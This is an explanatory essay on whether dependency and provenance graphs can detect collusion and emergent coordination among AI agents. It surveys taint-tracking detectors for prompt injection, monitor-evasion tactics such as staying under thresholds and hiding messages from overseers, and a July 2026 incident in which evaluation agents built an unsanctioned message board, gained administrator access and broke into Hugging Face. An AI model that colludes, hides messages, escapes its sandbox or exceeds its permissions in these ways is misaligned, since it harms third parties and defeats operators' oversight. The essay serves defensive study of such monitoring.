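# Whether explicit dependency graphs reveal emergent coordination among AI agents

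## The claim, and the kinds of graph it rests on

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work at the same time on one task or in a shared environment. Each agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) running inside a loop of ordinary software. On each turn, the model reads its instructions and whatever has arrived since its last turn, then writes a reply or a request. The software carries out any request and returns the result, and the loop repeats. Most requests go to tools, other programs such as a web search, a code interpreter or an email account. Developers usually give each agent a role in a few paragraphs of instructions and let the agents message one another. Many systems also have shared memory, a folder or database where agents can leave information for one another.

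The reasons for building such groups are mostly practical. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that any single agent is limited by its working space, training data and tools, and that a group can get around these limits by routing each piece of work to the agent that does it best or most cheaply. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of agents can fail in ways that tests of single agents do not catch, and names collusion as one of the main failures.

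The software that runs the agents can log every message, file and tool call. Anyone with the log can draw it as a dependency graph, in which each point is an agent, message, file or tool call, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first could affect, or did affect, the second. How much can an investigator learn from this graph about what the agents are doing together, without examining model internals (a model's weights and the numbers it computes while it runs)?

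### One team and four drawings of it

Suppose a company has three agents that write short briefings for its staff. The researcher searches the web and saves notes in a shared folder. The writer turns the notes into a draft. The checker compares the draft with the sources and approves it or sends it back.

The declared graph contains the links that the designers intended and wrote down. For this team, the links run from the researcher to the notes, then to the writer, the draft and the checker. Another link runs from the checker back to the writer for corrections, but none runs from the checker to the researcher.

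The observed graph holds the links that someone reconstructs afterwards from logs of what the agents did. For example, according to the log for a briefing on heat pumps, the researcher ran eleven searches, opened six pages and saved a notes file. The writer opened the file and produced a draft. The checker opened the draft and then the notes, where it added a line at the bottom asking for a second source on running costs. On its next turn, the researcher read that line and went to find one. This created a link from the checker to the researcher that no designer drew, and it exists only because both agents could write to the same folder. The link does no harm here and probably does some good. An auditor would find it by comparing the observed graph with the declared one.

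A communication graph shows only the agents and the messages they sent each other. For the heat-pump briefing, it has one arrow from the researcher to the writer ("the notes are ready") and a pair of arrows between the writer and the checker. The checker's request to the researcher is missing because it was made through a file rather than a message. Communication graphs are easy to collect and convenient for network statistics, but they leave out a lot of information.

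A provenance graph links an output back to the inputs, steps and agents that produced it. For example, arrows lead from the sentence in the final briefing that gives a heat pump's price back to the draft, then to a line in the notes, then to a web page, and then to the search that found the page and the researcher that ran it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey this last kind of graph in detail. Their points fall into artifacts, which have content that one can compare (a note, a tool's output, a claim in the answer), and occurrences, which have an actor and a time (a search, a file read, a handover between agents). They distinguish nine kinds of arrow, and the useful thing about the list is that it sorts arrows by how anybody could come to know them:

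- That the writer opened the notes, and that a draft came out of that turn, the software can log by itself.
- That the sentence about the price is a reworking of one line in the notes takes a comparison of the two texts.
- That the web page really bears the sentence out takes a judgment, by a person or another model.
- That the checker's remark changed the draft is a claim about what would have happened without the remark. To establish it, someone normally has to run the writer again with the remark removed, or trace the flow of information in some other way.

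The last of these matters most for coordination, but the log alone does not contain it. According to Wang and colleagues, a log records that an agent produced a message but "never that the outcome would have differed without it". Most arrows in an observed graph therefore mean "could have affected". Establishing "did affect" takes about one rerun per candidate arrow, and more in practice, because a language model's output varies between runs even when nothing is changed.

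The word "declared" has a second use in this literature. Wang and colleagues apply it to links that an agent reports about itself, such as a citation it attaches to a claim. They rank these links as the weakest evidence because a model can cite a page it never used. A graph declared by a system's designers has a different weakness, since it may quickly go out of date even if the designers described the system honestly.

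### What coordination, collusion and the rest would look like

Agents coordinate when their actions fit together in a way that would be unlikely if each had acted independently of the others and of any common cause. The evidence for coordination comes from a comparison over many runs. Suppose the company has kept 200 briefings. The writer left out the list of sources in 60 of them (30%), the checker approved without opening a single source in 50 (25%), and both happened in 41. If the two habits were independent, both would be expected in only 15 briefings (30% of 25% of 200).

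An "urgent" flag on 50 of the requests explains all of the overlap. On the urgent requests, the writer dropped the list 45 times and the checker skipped the sources 45 times; on the other 150, the counts were 15 and 5. Chance alone predicts an overlap of 40.5 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, which add up to the observed 41. The flag is a common cause, meaning something that affects two agents and so makes them behave alike although neither affects the other. The two agents did coordinate in the broad sense of the word, but there is no remaining overlap for a private understanding between them to explain.

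Collusion is coordination by some agents toward an end that the operator or the rules do not allow. Hammond and colleagues note that no universal definition exists. In economics and law the word generally means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, and for AI systems they settle on cooperation that is unwanted. They also doubt that two familiar tests carry over to AI. Intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading program, and the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion, which depends on whether the parties communicated, may blur for agents whose communication can look nothing like ours. To show collusion in the briefing team, one would need to find the excess overlap, rule out the urgent flag and similar causes, and identify a rule that the pair was breaking. An instruction to the checker to open every source would be such a rule. Without that instruction the graph would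 be identical, but the problem would be a badly specified checker rather than collusion.

Division of labour is coordination in which agents take on different, complementary parts of a task. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report for which one agent collects news and filings, another extracts the figures, another analyses trends, and the agent that assigned the work combines the results. A provenance graph is close to direct evidence of this kind of coordination because it records which agent made each part and from what inputs. It does not establish whether the group can do something that none of its members can, which would require testing whether each agent fails at the whole task alone.

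A strategy is emergent when it arises from the agents' interaction or training and the designers never specified it. Showing this requires the instructions and the declared graph, to establish that nobody asked for the behaviour, and a comparison with the same agents acting alone. Hammond and colleagues use a slightly different test, whether the whole shows a behaviour that no part shows alone. They say such behaviour is hard to identify, and in early 2025 they knew of no case of advanced AI agents forming a collective with goals or abilities of its own.

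### Two strengths of the claim, and who holds them

The strong form of the claim is that an investigator with a good enough dependency graph can detect collusion, division of labour and collective strategies from the points and arrows alone, without looking inside the models. The weak form is that the graph narrows the search to the agents, files and exchanges that deserve a closer look. The investigator then studies these by other means, such as reading the messages, rerunning a step, questioning the operator or examining the models.

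Tomašev and colleagues lean toward the strong form of the claim in one sentence, where they argue that a group of agents may turn out easier to govern than one very capable system, because the task changes from aligning an opaque process inside a model to "regulating a transparent, external system of interactions". Their monitoring plans rely heavily on graphs. Overseers would track transactions, dependencies and flows of information. They would search the transaction network for circular payments, or for price-fixing within a cluster of supposedly independent agents. They would also search the interaction graph for stable, busy sub-networks that might be solidifying into an "intelligence core", a cluster whose joint abilities approach those of a general intelligence even though no member's do.

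Taken as a whole, though, the paper supports the weak form of the claim. The sentence is about governing a system, not detecting what its agents are doing, and the rest of the paper is much more cautious. Graph monitoring belongs to one of four layers of defence, and the other three are market rules, safety requirements for each agent, and regulation. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers because they think no individual measure is likely to be sufficient. The requirements for each agent include interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but they do not think it can yet replace thorough testing of behaviour. They also warn that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating directly.

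*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of agents, also supports adding a graph to other checks. Its monitoring covers single agents and suspicious pairs, and it lists the lack of whole-network analysis as a gap to fill. The survey by Wang and colleagues makes a case for using provenance graphs for verification, attribution, debugging, safety enforcement, audit and recovery. It doesn't list detecting collusion, so citing it for that purpose extends its argument. An auditor might reasonably do so, but the survey supplies no evidence that provenance graphs detect collusion.

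Hammond and colleagues recommend both monitoring networks of agents as networks, including how clusters form and which agents become central, and developing interpretability tools to detect collusion. They are less hopeful about using interpretability to find a group's goals, since methods for reading one model's goals might not transfer easily to a goal that no single model has. This favours the graph, because a plan spread over five agents need not be contained in any one agent's internals.

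*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for examining models' internals. It argues that agents that collude without putting it into words may limit what anyone can catch by reading transcripts, so it uses probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. A communication graph contains less information than the transcript it comes from, so it can hardly reveal more. Yet the paper calls its method "complementary" to transcript monitoring, so the remaining disagreement is about how far the graph can be relied on.

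### The argument from independence

A respectable argument for the strong claim comes from the theory of causal graphs. If every event (a message, a file, a tool call, one turn of one agent) is a separate point with a time attached, arrows run only forward in time, so even a back-and-forth conversation makes no loops. Each event depends on the events with arrows into it, plus some chance of its own, such as the randomness in how a language model picks its next word.

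Now take an action A by one agent and an action B by another, and trace both back as far as the arrows go. Suppose that no path leads from A to B or from B to A, and that no earlier event has paths to both. Then the two histories have no event in common. A is a function of one set of chance events and B is a function of an entirely separate set. If the graph is complete, nothing unrecorded ties the two sets together, and so

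P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

This is the calculation that gave 15 briefings above. It also implies that if two actions coincide at a rate higher than the product, there must be a path from one to the other or a common cause behind both, and a complete graph contains it.

One exception is that selection on a shared outcome can make independent actions look coordinated. Suppose the researcher and the writer are each slow on half of their jobs, independently of each other, and a briefing misses its deadline only when both are slow. If the company archives only the briefings that met the deadline, three equally common combinations remain. In the archive, the writer is always fast when the researcher is slow, but fast only half the time when the researcher is fast. This pattern arises because the archive omits the jobs on which both were slow, though it looks as if the writer is covering for the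 researcher.

Hammond and colleagues give a short version of the argument in a footnote. They write that for two decisions to become correlated, some information must pass between the systems that determine them, either through explicit communication or through a common cause or process. The argument also needs a condition about selection, which they do not discuss there. They add that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for agents to work together.

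This approach is attractive because it does not depend on how clever the agents are. Two very capable models may hide a message inside an innocent-looking sentence, but the sentence still has to pass from one to the other, and a complete record shows that transfer as an arrow. Reading the text offers no comparable guarantee, because a good enough disguise will fool the reader.

In practice, though, the argument is useful mainly for ruling out coordination between unconnected agents. If the company runs a second team in another building that shares no folder, tool, instruction or underlying model with the first, and the record is complete, an auditor can rule out coordination between the two teams. The argument can't rule out coordination within one team. The designers built paths between the researcher, the writer and the checker, and three agents running on copies of one model have a common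 cause even before they communicate. A path makes coordination possible, but the argument can't establish whether the agents used it, or for what.

### Three premises

To get from "coordination needs a route" to "the graph reveals coordination", the strong claim has to assume three more things:

1. The record is complete.
2. Coordination leaves a distinctive pattern in it.
3. Innocent work does not leave the same pattern.

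Completeness is a demanding assumption. If the company's folder logs who saves a file but not who opens one, the checker's request to the researcher disappears from the observed graph, and the researcher seems to have looked for a second source unprompted. The company also cannot easily find out how much is missing, because unlogged events leave no record to count. Wang and colleagues report no agreed measure of trace completeness in the work they surveyed. They suggest building a test system that logs everything, running the ordinary logger beside it, and counting what the ordinary logger missed. This would give a figure for the test system, but applying it to the real system would mean assuming that similar events go unlogged there.

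It is not always clear whether two points in the graph are one agent or two because, as Tomašev and colleagues observe, agents may be deleted and restarted, may be copied, or may create their own proxies and sub-agents. Someone may also edit the log. Tomašev and colleagues propose an append-only ledger, with each entry cryptographically chained to the one before. This would protect existing entries, but it would not supply links that the logger missed.

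The second premise requires a signature, some shape that the relevant kind of coordination produces. Tomašev and colleagues suggest circular transactions, clusters that move their prices together, and dense sub-networks that persist. These are reasonable places to start, but agents can adapt to a known signature. Tomašev and colleagues predict that advanced agents will keep their activity just under any fixed threshold, for instance by spacing out their transactions, and therefore want monitors to use changing measures that the agents do not know.

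Hidden messages are a harder case, because a communication graph has the same arrow in it whether or not the text contains a secret. Hammond and colleagues recount an experiment by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues in which one language model had to pass a secret to another without being detected by an equally capable overseer. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no such ability. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

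Harmless coordination can produce the same graph shapes as collusion. A circular flow between a cluster of agents is suspicious in a market, but in the briefing team it is the correction loop between writer and checker, and the designers would worry if it were absent. A stable sub-network with heavy traffic could be an emerging intelligence core, or three agents that are good at writing briefings. If collusion is rare, most of the teams flagged by graph shape alone may be innocent, which weakens the strong claim. Suppose a detector that looks only at graph shapes flags 90% of the teams that collude (its recall) and 5% of those that do not (its false-alarm rate). Both figures are invented, and rather generous. If one team in a thousand colludes, then out of 1,000 teams the detector flags about 0.9 colluding teams and 50 innocent ones, or about 55 false alarms for every correct one.

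Those numbers are acceptable for the weak claim. An investigator who narrows 1,000 teams to 51 has avoided most of the work, and can read those teams' messages or rerun the suspicious steps before accusing anybody. The weak claim can also hold when the record is partial and the patterns are only more common among colluders than among other teams. But the log must contain some trace of the relevant link, or at least of the odd behaviour it produces. Otherwise the colluding team will be among the 949 that the investigator doesn't examine.

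## TaintBench: tracing how content passes through tools, memory and agents

Investigators looking for undeclared links can borrow methods from software security, where auditors have long traced an attacker's data from where it enters a program to where it does damage. Several groups have adapted these methods to AI agents since 2025. TaintBench, a set of 400 test scenarios from 2026, measures how well two of the adapted methods work.

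### From a log to a graph

To build a provenance graph, software first turns each line of the log into an event with a subject, an operation, an object and a time. A shortened log for the heat-pump briefing might look like this:

| Time | Subject | Operation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | researcher | read | web page |
| 10:05 | researcher | wrote | notes |
| 10:11 | writer | read | notes |
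| 10:12 | writer | read | last year's briefing |
| 10:20 | writer | wrote | draft |

The software then joins events that share an object. The researcher wrote the notes at 10:05 and the writer read them at 10:11, so a path runs from the web page through the notes to the draft. If the checker adds a line to the notes at 10:30, the software adds a separate point to the graph for the new version of the notes. Otherwise the checker's line would appear to have fed into a draft that already existed.

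The usual vocabulary for such graphs comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the body that sets technical standards for the web. It has entities (such as files), activities (such as one turn of an agent) and agents, who bear some responsibility for what happens. Three of its relations matter most here:

- *Used*: the writer's turn used the notes and last year's briefing.
- *Was generated by*: the draft was generated by the writer's turn.
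- *Was derived from*: the draft was derived from the notes.

The log alone can't establish derivation. Suppose the writer opened last year's briefing, saw that its prices were out of date and took nothing from it. The log would have the same entries for the old briefing as for the notes. W3C gives a similar example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. A chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and the standard leaves open how to establish the rest.

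### Following a mark, and why language models break the method

Taint tracking follows data from one source, for example a web page that anyone can edit, through such a graph. The auditor marks the data, and whenever the program copies marked data or computes something from it, the result gets the mark too. Before a sensitive action (a "sink"), such as sending an email or running code, the auditor checks whether the data going into it is marked.

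This works in ordinary software because every instruction has a short list of inputs. A line of code that adds a price and a tax depends on those two values. A language model instead computes each word from all the text in its context window, which may include the user's request, forty web pages and a long correspondence with other agents, and any of that text could have influenced the word.

One response is to mark the output with everything that was in the window. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, take this approach in FIDES, which they built at Microsoft to stop prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a page or email that an agent will read. Each piece of data has a label, and text made from several pieces gets a label that combines theirs:

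label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least strict label that is at least as strict as every input label. If each label lists who may read a document, the combined label lists only the people who appear on every list. For example, if Ann and Bob may read one memo and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

This caution helps prevent attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a public test set for such attacks. But the same caution is much less useful for finding out what influenced what. An agent that reads 20 pages and then makes 15 tool calls gets 300 arrows, even if most of the calls depended on one or two pages. Researchers call this label creep. FIDES limits it by keeping some tool results in variables, which the main model can pass along without reading.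 When the main model needs a fact from one of them, a second model with no access to tools extracts it in a fixed format. With GPT-4o and the policies switched on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic design without these features.

The opposite response is to draw an arrow only where text from the source appears in the output. This misses paraphrases and translations. It also misses cases where the source changed what the agent did but contributed no text to the output, such as when a web page leads an agent to use a different tool.

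*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a two-step check for privacy leaks. Cautious marking first identifies the private records that could have reached an outgoing text. A separate model then receives only those records and the text, and looks for paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references.

### NeuroTaint and its three kinds of flow

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) applies a similar approach to an agent's whole run. Its tool, NeuroTaint, audits the log after the run ends. It needs the tool calls with their inputs and results, the memory operations, and the model's written reasoning, but not model internals. The auditor lists which tools count as sources and which as sinks.

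The core of NeuroTaint is a Dynamic Context Provenance Graph. Each point is one tool call, with its inputs, session and the marks on its data. Each arrow records where a mark came from, which check found the link, and with what confidence. When an agent stores something in memory, NeuroTaint saves the marks with it and restores them when an agent retrieves the content, even days later.

Cai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flow:

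- *Explicit content propagation* means that content from the source is still recognisable in the sink. In one scenario, a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, reworded as polished analysis. The memo goes on to describe the patient's lung cancer and treatment without quoting the note.
- *Implicit control influence* means that the source changed whether or how the agent acted, but its content doesn't appear in the action. A poisoned search result announces that all results must go to an outside address before any code runs, and the agent sends them there. (The example is not quite pure, because the attacker's web address appears in both the search result and the tool call.)
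- *Asynchronous provenance reuse* means that content crosses from one session to another or passes through stored memory. An agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on day 1, and on day 4 it retrieves the forecast and puts the figure in a report.

Asynchronous reuse overlaps with the other kinds. NeuroTaint reports it only if the stored content is recognisable in the sink or seems to have changed the agent's decision.

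Whenever an agent reaches a sink, NeuroTaint uses the graph to find every source with a path to it, then compares the source's content with the content of the action. There are four checks, from the cheapest to the most general:

1. NeuroTaint adds a unique random code to whatever the source returns, and looks for the code in the sink.
2. It finds the longest sequence that the two texts share and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 or more normally counts as a link.
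3. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and NeuroTaint measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. The usual threshold is 0.60, where 1 is identical.
4. NeuroTaint repeats the comparison of meaning on small chunks of the source, because one malicious paragraph barely affects the average of a long page.

If all four find nothing, NeuroTaint tests whether the source caused the tool call. It replaces the source's content with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint draws the arrow.

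This takes much less computation than rerunning the agent, but it also makes the "did affect" arrows weaker evidence. Cai and colleagues define influence by what would happen in a run with the source neutralised, but in the prompt they print, they ask a model to predict what would happen. The confidence score is the model's own estimate, and they warn against treating it as a calibrated probability. Removing sources one at a time can also miss a case that matters for studying coordination. If the writer and the checker both told the researcher to drop a web page, removing either instruction alone would change nothing, so neither would get an arrow.

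### What the 400 scenarios measured

TaintBench has 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. Content from the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink in half of the scenarios but not in the other half, where the source and sink may still both appear. Two authors reviewed all the scenarios before scoring anything. The agents ran each scenario five times on gpt-4.1-mini, and a scenario counted as flagged if the detector flagged at least three runs.

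The headline score is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

NeuroTaint scored 0.928, with precision of 0.921 and recall of 0.935. FIDES, which served as the baseline, scored 0.522. The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each question about cause used 457 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The counts behind the scores are more informative:

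| Scenario | Number | Flags from NeuroTaint | Flags from FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content or influence reaches the sink* | | | |
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Scattered fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| *Nothing reaches the sink* | | | |
| Ordinary non-propagating cases | 140 | 1 | 94 |
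| Shared clean cases | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Same topic, but no link | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Sink content available from general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Most of NeuroTaint's advantage comes from judging meaning and cause. The benchmark classifies 60 of its 200 scenarios with propagation as needing only an exact or near-exact text match. The other 140 require comparing meaning or judging cause, and NeuroTaint detected 127 of them, compared with 63 for FIDES. NeuroTaint also avoided nearly all of the false alarms that FIDES raised by treating a path from source to sink as strong evidence of propagation. FIDES flagged 54% of the scenarios with propagation and 53% of those without, so on this benchmark the existence of a path was almost no help in determining whether content had travelled along it.

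The gap may overstate NeuroTaint's advantage, though. A detector that flagged every scenario would have scored 0.667, well above FIDES. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, which looks more like a set-up problem than a weakness in the method, but excluding those four raises its score only to about 0.58. Costa and colleagues also designed FIDES to block actions during a run, not to explain them afterwards. The team that built NeuroTaint also built TaintBench, and the benchmark's categories closely follow NeuroTaint's own checks. On two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, which label unsafe actions instead of propagation, the two tools scored nearly the same. Wang and colleagues list both tools as preprints without peer review, and recommend more caution about results in this area than about work on citing sources.

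NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios with a shared topic, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to detect coordination. Agents on a team usually work on the same topic, so two agents that read about heat pumps separately could easily produce texts that look as if one had drawn on the other. With only 14 cases the error rate is uncertain, but it is probably high.

Results also depend on the model that runs the agents. With claude-opus-4-6 in place of gpt-4.1-mini, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before they reach the sink. The labels record what each scenario was meant to produce, so an attack that the model doesn't carry out can still count as a miss for the detector.

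TaintBench tests whether content travels, and none of its labels concern collusion. The attacker is an outsider who publishes web pages, sends emails or plants entries in a database. Cai and colleagues leave out hidden-message techniques such as look-alike characters. An auditor searching for collusion in the briefing team would have to treat the agents' own messages as sources. Nearly everything the team produced would then be correctly marked, because the team's job is to pass content along.

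The results do support using the graph to narrow a search. Cai and colleagues gave the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged to a second language model, which judged whether each action was unsafe enough to block. When that model was claude-opus-4-6, it confirmed 179 of the 187 correct flags and dismissed all 16 false alarms.

### Joining the records of several agents

Some attacks are visible only in a graph that covers the whole team of agents. *SafeFlow* (2026) distinguishes unsafe links between source and sink that are visible in one agent's view from those that become explicit only when messages, delegated tasks and tool calls from several agents are combined. Its graph therefore has nodes for tasks, messages, tool events and agent states, each with its own set of labels.

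MAScope, described by Wei, Shen and colleagues in the short conference paper *Poster*, combines agents' messages and tool calls with lower-level events from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can record every program start, file access and network connection. MAScope matches the two sets of records by time and by shared identifiers such as file paths.

In the worked example, a planning agent divides a job among three others. A web agent downloads a file called config.pdf, a code agent reads it and updates a script, and an executor agent runs the script. The PDF causes the code agent to add instructions to the script. Every step looks normal in the agents' own log, but the kernel's records show the script opening a private login key and sending it to an outside server. Joining the log with the kernel's records gives one path from the download to the theft.

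MAScope then checks each path against three policies: whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data goes to an unauthorised destination, and whether each agent stays within its role. These checks could catch collusion in which an agent steps outside its role or leaks sensitive data. They would probably miss a writing agent and a checking agent that had quietly settled on lower standards, since both would be doing their assigned jobs and no data would leave the company.

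The poster's evidence is this one case. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) test the system more fully in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, where it is called AScope. They built ten attack scenarios, each with about 2,000 log entries, and marked the attack paths by hand. AScope identified 55 of the 72 malicious points, with 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 85.3%. It recovered only 13 of the 23 complete paths, with 3 false ones, for an F1 of 66.7%.

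These scenarios are good evidence that joining records helps. When the same auditing model applied the same policies to the raw logs, without a graph, its F1 for malicious points fell from 85.3% to 21.9%. G-SafeGuard, which looks for suspicious links in a graph of the agents' messages, scored 9.5%. That comparison is probably unfair to G-SafeGuard, because much of an attack that runs through files, programs and network connections doesn't appear in the messages.

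AScope did worse when it had no kernel records. On 645 AgentDojo runs, it and a rival detector, AlignmentCheck, received the same application logs and used the same auditing model. Each caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks, but AScope raised false alarms on 22.7% of the other runs, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. Cai, Wei and colleagues conclude that AScope had trouble separating runs where an injection succeeded from runs where it only reached the agent, both of which contained a path from the malicious text.

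The way AScope ranks paths may also matter for coordination that unfolds slowly. It gives each event *i* a risk weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and adds the weights up along the path, with a discount for age:

score = Σ γ<sup>(t<sub>end</sub> − t<sub>i</sub>)</sup> × w<sub>i</sub>

Here *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time of the event, *t<sub>end</sub>* is the time of the last event on the path, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the highest-scoring paths go to the model that makes the final judgment. If γ is below 1, agents that leave long gaps between steps get lower scores than agents that take the same steps quickly.

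### When only the final text is left

All of these methods need logs. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who has only the finished document, perhaps because someone pasted it into an email or because privacy rules blocked access to the logs. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, has to be in place before the agents start writing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. A reader won't notice the shift, but an auditor who holds the keys can move a window along the text, score it against each key, and find where one agent's pattern changes to another's.

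In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. A language model, gpt-5-mini, got 19% to 32% right when guessing from the text alone. Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered names help to find the agent responsible for a failure. When questioned about the transcript in one standard way, a model named the right agent 54% of the time. Removing the agents' names cut this to 4%, and using the names recovered from the hidden signals raised it to 24%.

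The recovered graph shows whose text follows whose in the document, which may not match who sent messages to whom. The method also depends on agents honestly applying their keys, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. Nian and colleagues do not address agents that suppress or forge the signal. Even honest rewording would hide some of what a provenance graph records. If the writer rephrases a sentence from the researcher's notes, the new sentence has the writer's signal, and the auditor cannot tell from that signal that the researcher contributed anything.

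## The unsanctioned message board of OpenAI's agents, July 2026

TaintBench's scenarios are short, and its creators decided in advance which content should travel where. In the summer of 2026, three investigators had to reconstruct the links among more than a thousand agents in a system whose designers had intended none. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. The agents found one another through a shared software store, turned it into a message board, and used it to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

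Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did and why, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI's own technical report covers the earlier history and security in more detail. Both accounts depend heavily on OpenAI's records, because OpenAI supplied the investigators' data. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report.

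### A declared graph with one arrow missing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment with no direct internet access. The agents could still install software packages from an internal store, which ran on a product called Artifactory.

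The declared graph for one agent has three points, which are the agent, its target program and the store. Arrows run both ways between the agent and the target, and one arrow runs from the store to the agent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and no declared arrow connects any two of them. If the store only supplied packages, it could at most be a common cause, by giving every agent the same software.

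But the store also kept traces of what each agent had requested, and other agents could see them. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could notice one another's package installations before any of them tried to communicate. The graph therefore also needs an arrow from each agent to the store, which creates a path from every agent to every other agent that looks there. The roughly 1,200 agents that ended up on the board form about 720,000 possible pairs.

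An auditor who trusted the designers' version of the graph would have ruled out contact between all of these pairs because it showed them as independent. Drawing the arrows in both directions would have removed that argument for every pair. Writing a harmless file from one sandbox and looking for it from another could have settled the question before the run.

The agents could talk without breaking anything. OpenAI says the agents built the first board, in May, with the shared credentials they had received for installing packages. The July board again required only the permissions needed to install a package.

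### From the first note to the discovery

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | During training, one agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own. | |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet, partly with information from the board. | An internal team saw an agent using the board. |
| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator access to the store. | Responders traced an alert to the board but did not stop the run. |
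| July 4–6 | Heavy traffic from agents took the store offline. | Responders found the break-in and switched to a fresh store, which erased the board. |
| July 7–8 | Agents started new boards. | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. |
| July 10–13 | Agents found Hugging Face credentials, broke in and spread through its systems. | |
| July 19–20 | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the runs and, a day later, to connect them with Hugging Face. |

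On June 27, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services answer. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as an improvised message board. This discovery matters most for the claim about graphs because responders had found a link missing from the declared graph, two weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

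Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this alert and the sighting in May among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It adds that the leaders responsible for incident response, who had the authority to stop the run, did not understand the significance of the undeclared contact between agents, even after the outage in July.

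After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the routes that agents had used to gain administrator access. These changes addressed the break-in, but agents could still leave notes for one another, and a new board appeared within a day of the first new runs. The old messages were gone, so they could not have caused its return. OpenAI states that the agents that rebuilt the board had been trained while an earlier one existed, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. A graph that begins on July 7 leaves out this possible cause.

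The discovery on July 20 depended on combining the records of two companies, each of which had logs for part of the attack's path. Hugging Face had disclosed an attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and that its investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's store and the same outside account. In all, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

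### Rebuilding the observed graph

A graph drawn from a log of traffic to and from the store would have been a star, with the board in the middle and an arrow between it and each agent, and would not have shown who was talking to whom. To find that out, Wijk and colleagues had to separate the messages from everything else in the store, identify their writers and readers, and put the events in order.

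OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the part of the store that had served as the main board. It contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with a marker that the agents used for messages. Most of these were pieces of larger files. After joining the pieces, the investigators counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They believe the entries they could not classify contain a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages, which would bring the total to over 70,000. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

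The second source was a set of transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, mostly chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check the set's coverage, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, but they could find the writers of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them to the transcripts, and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

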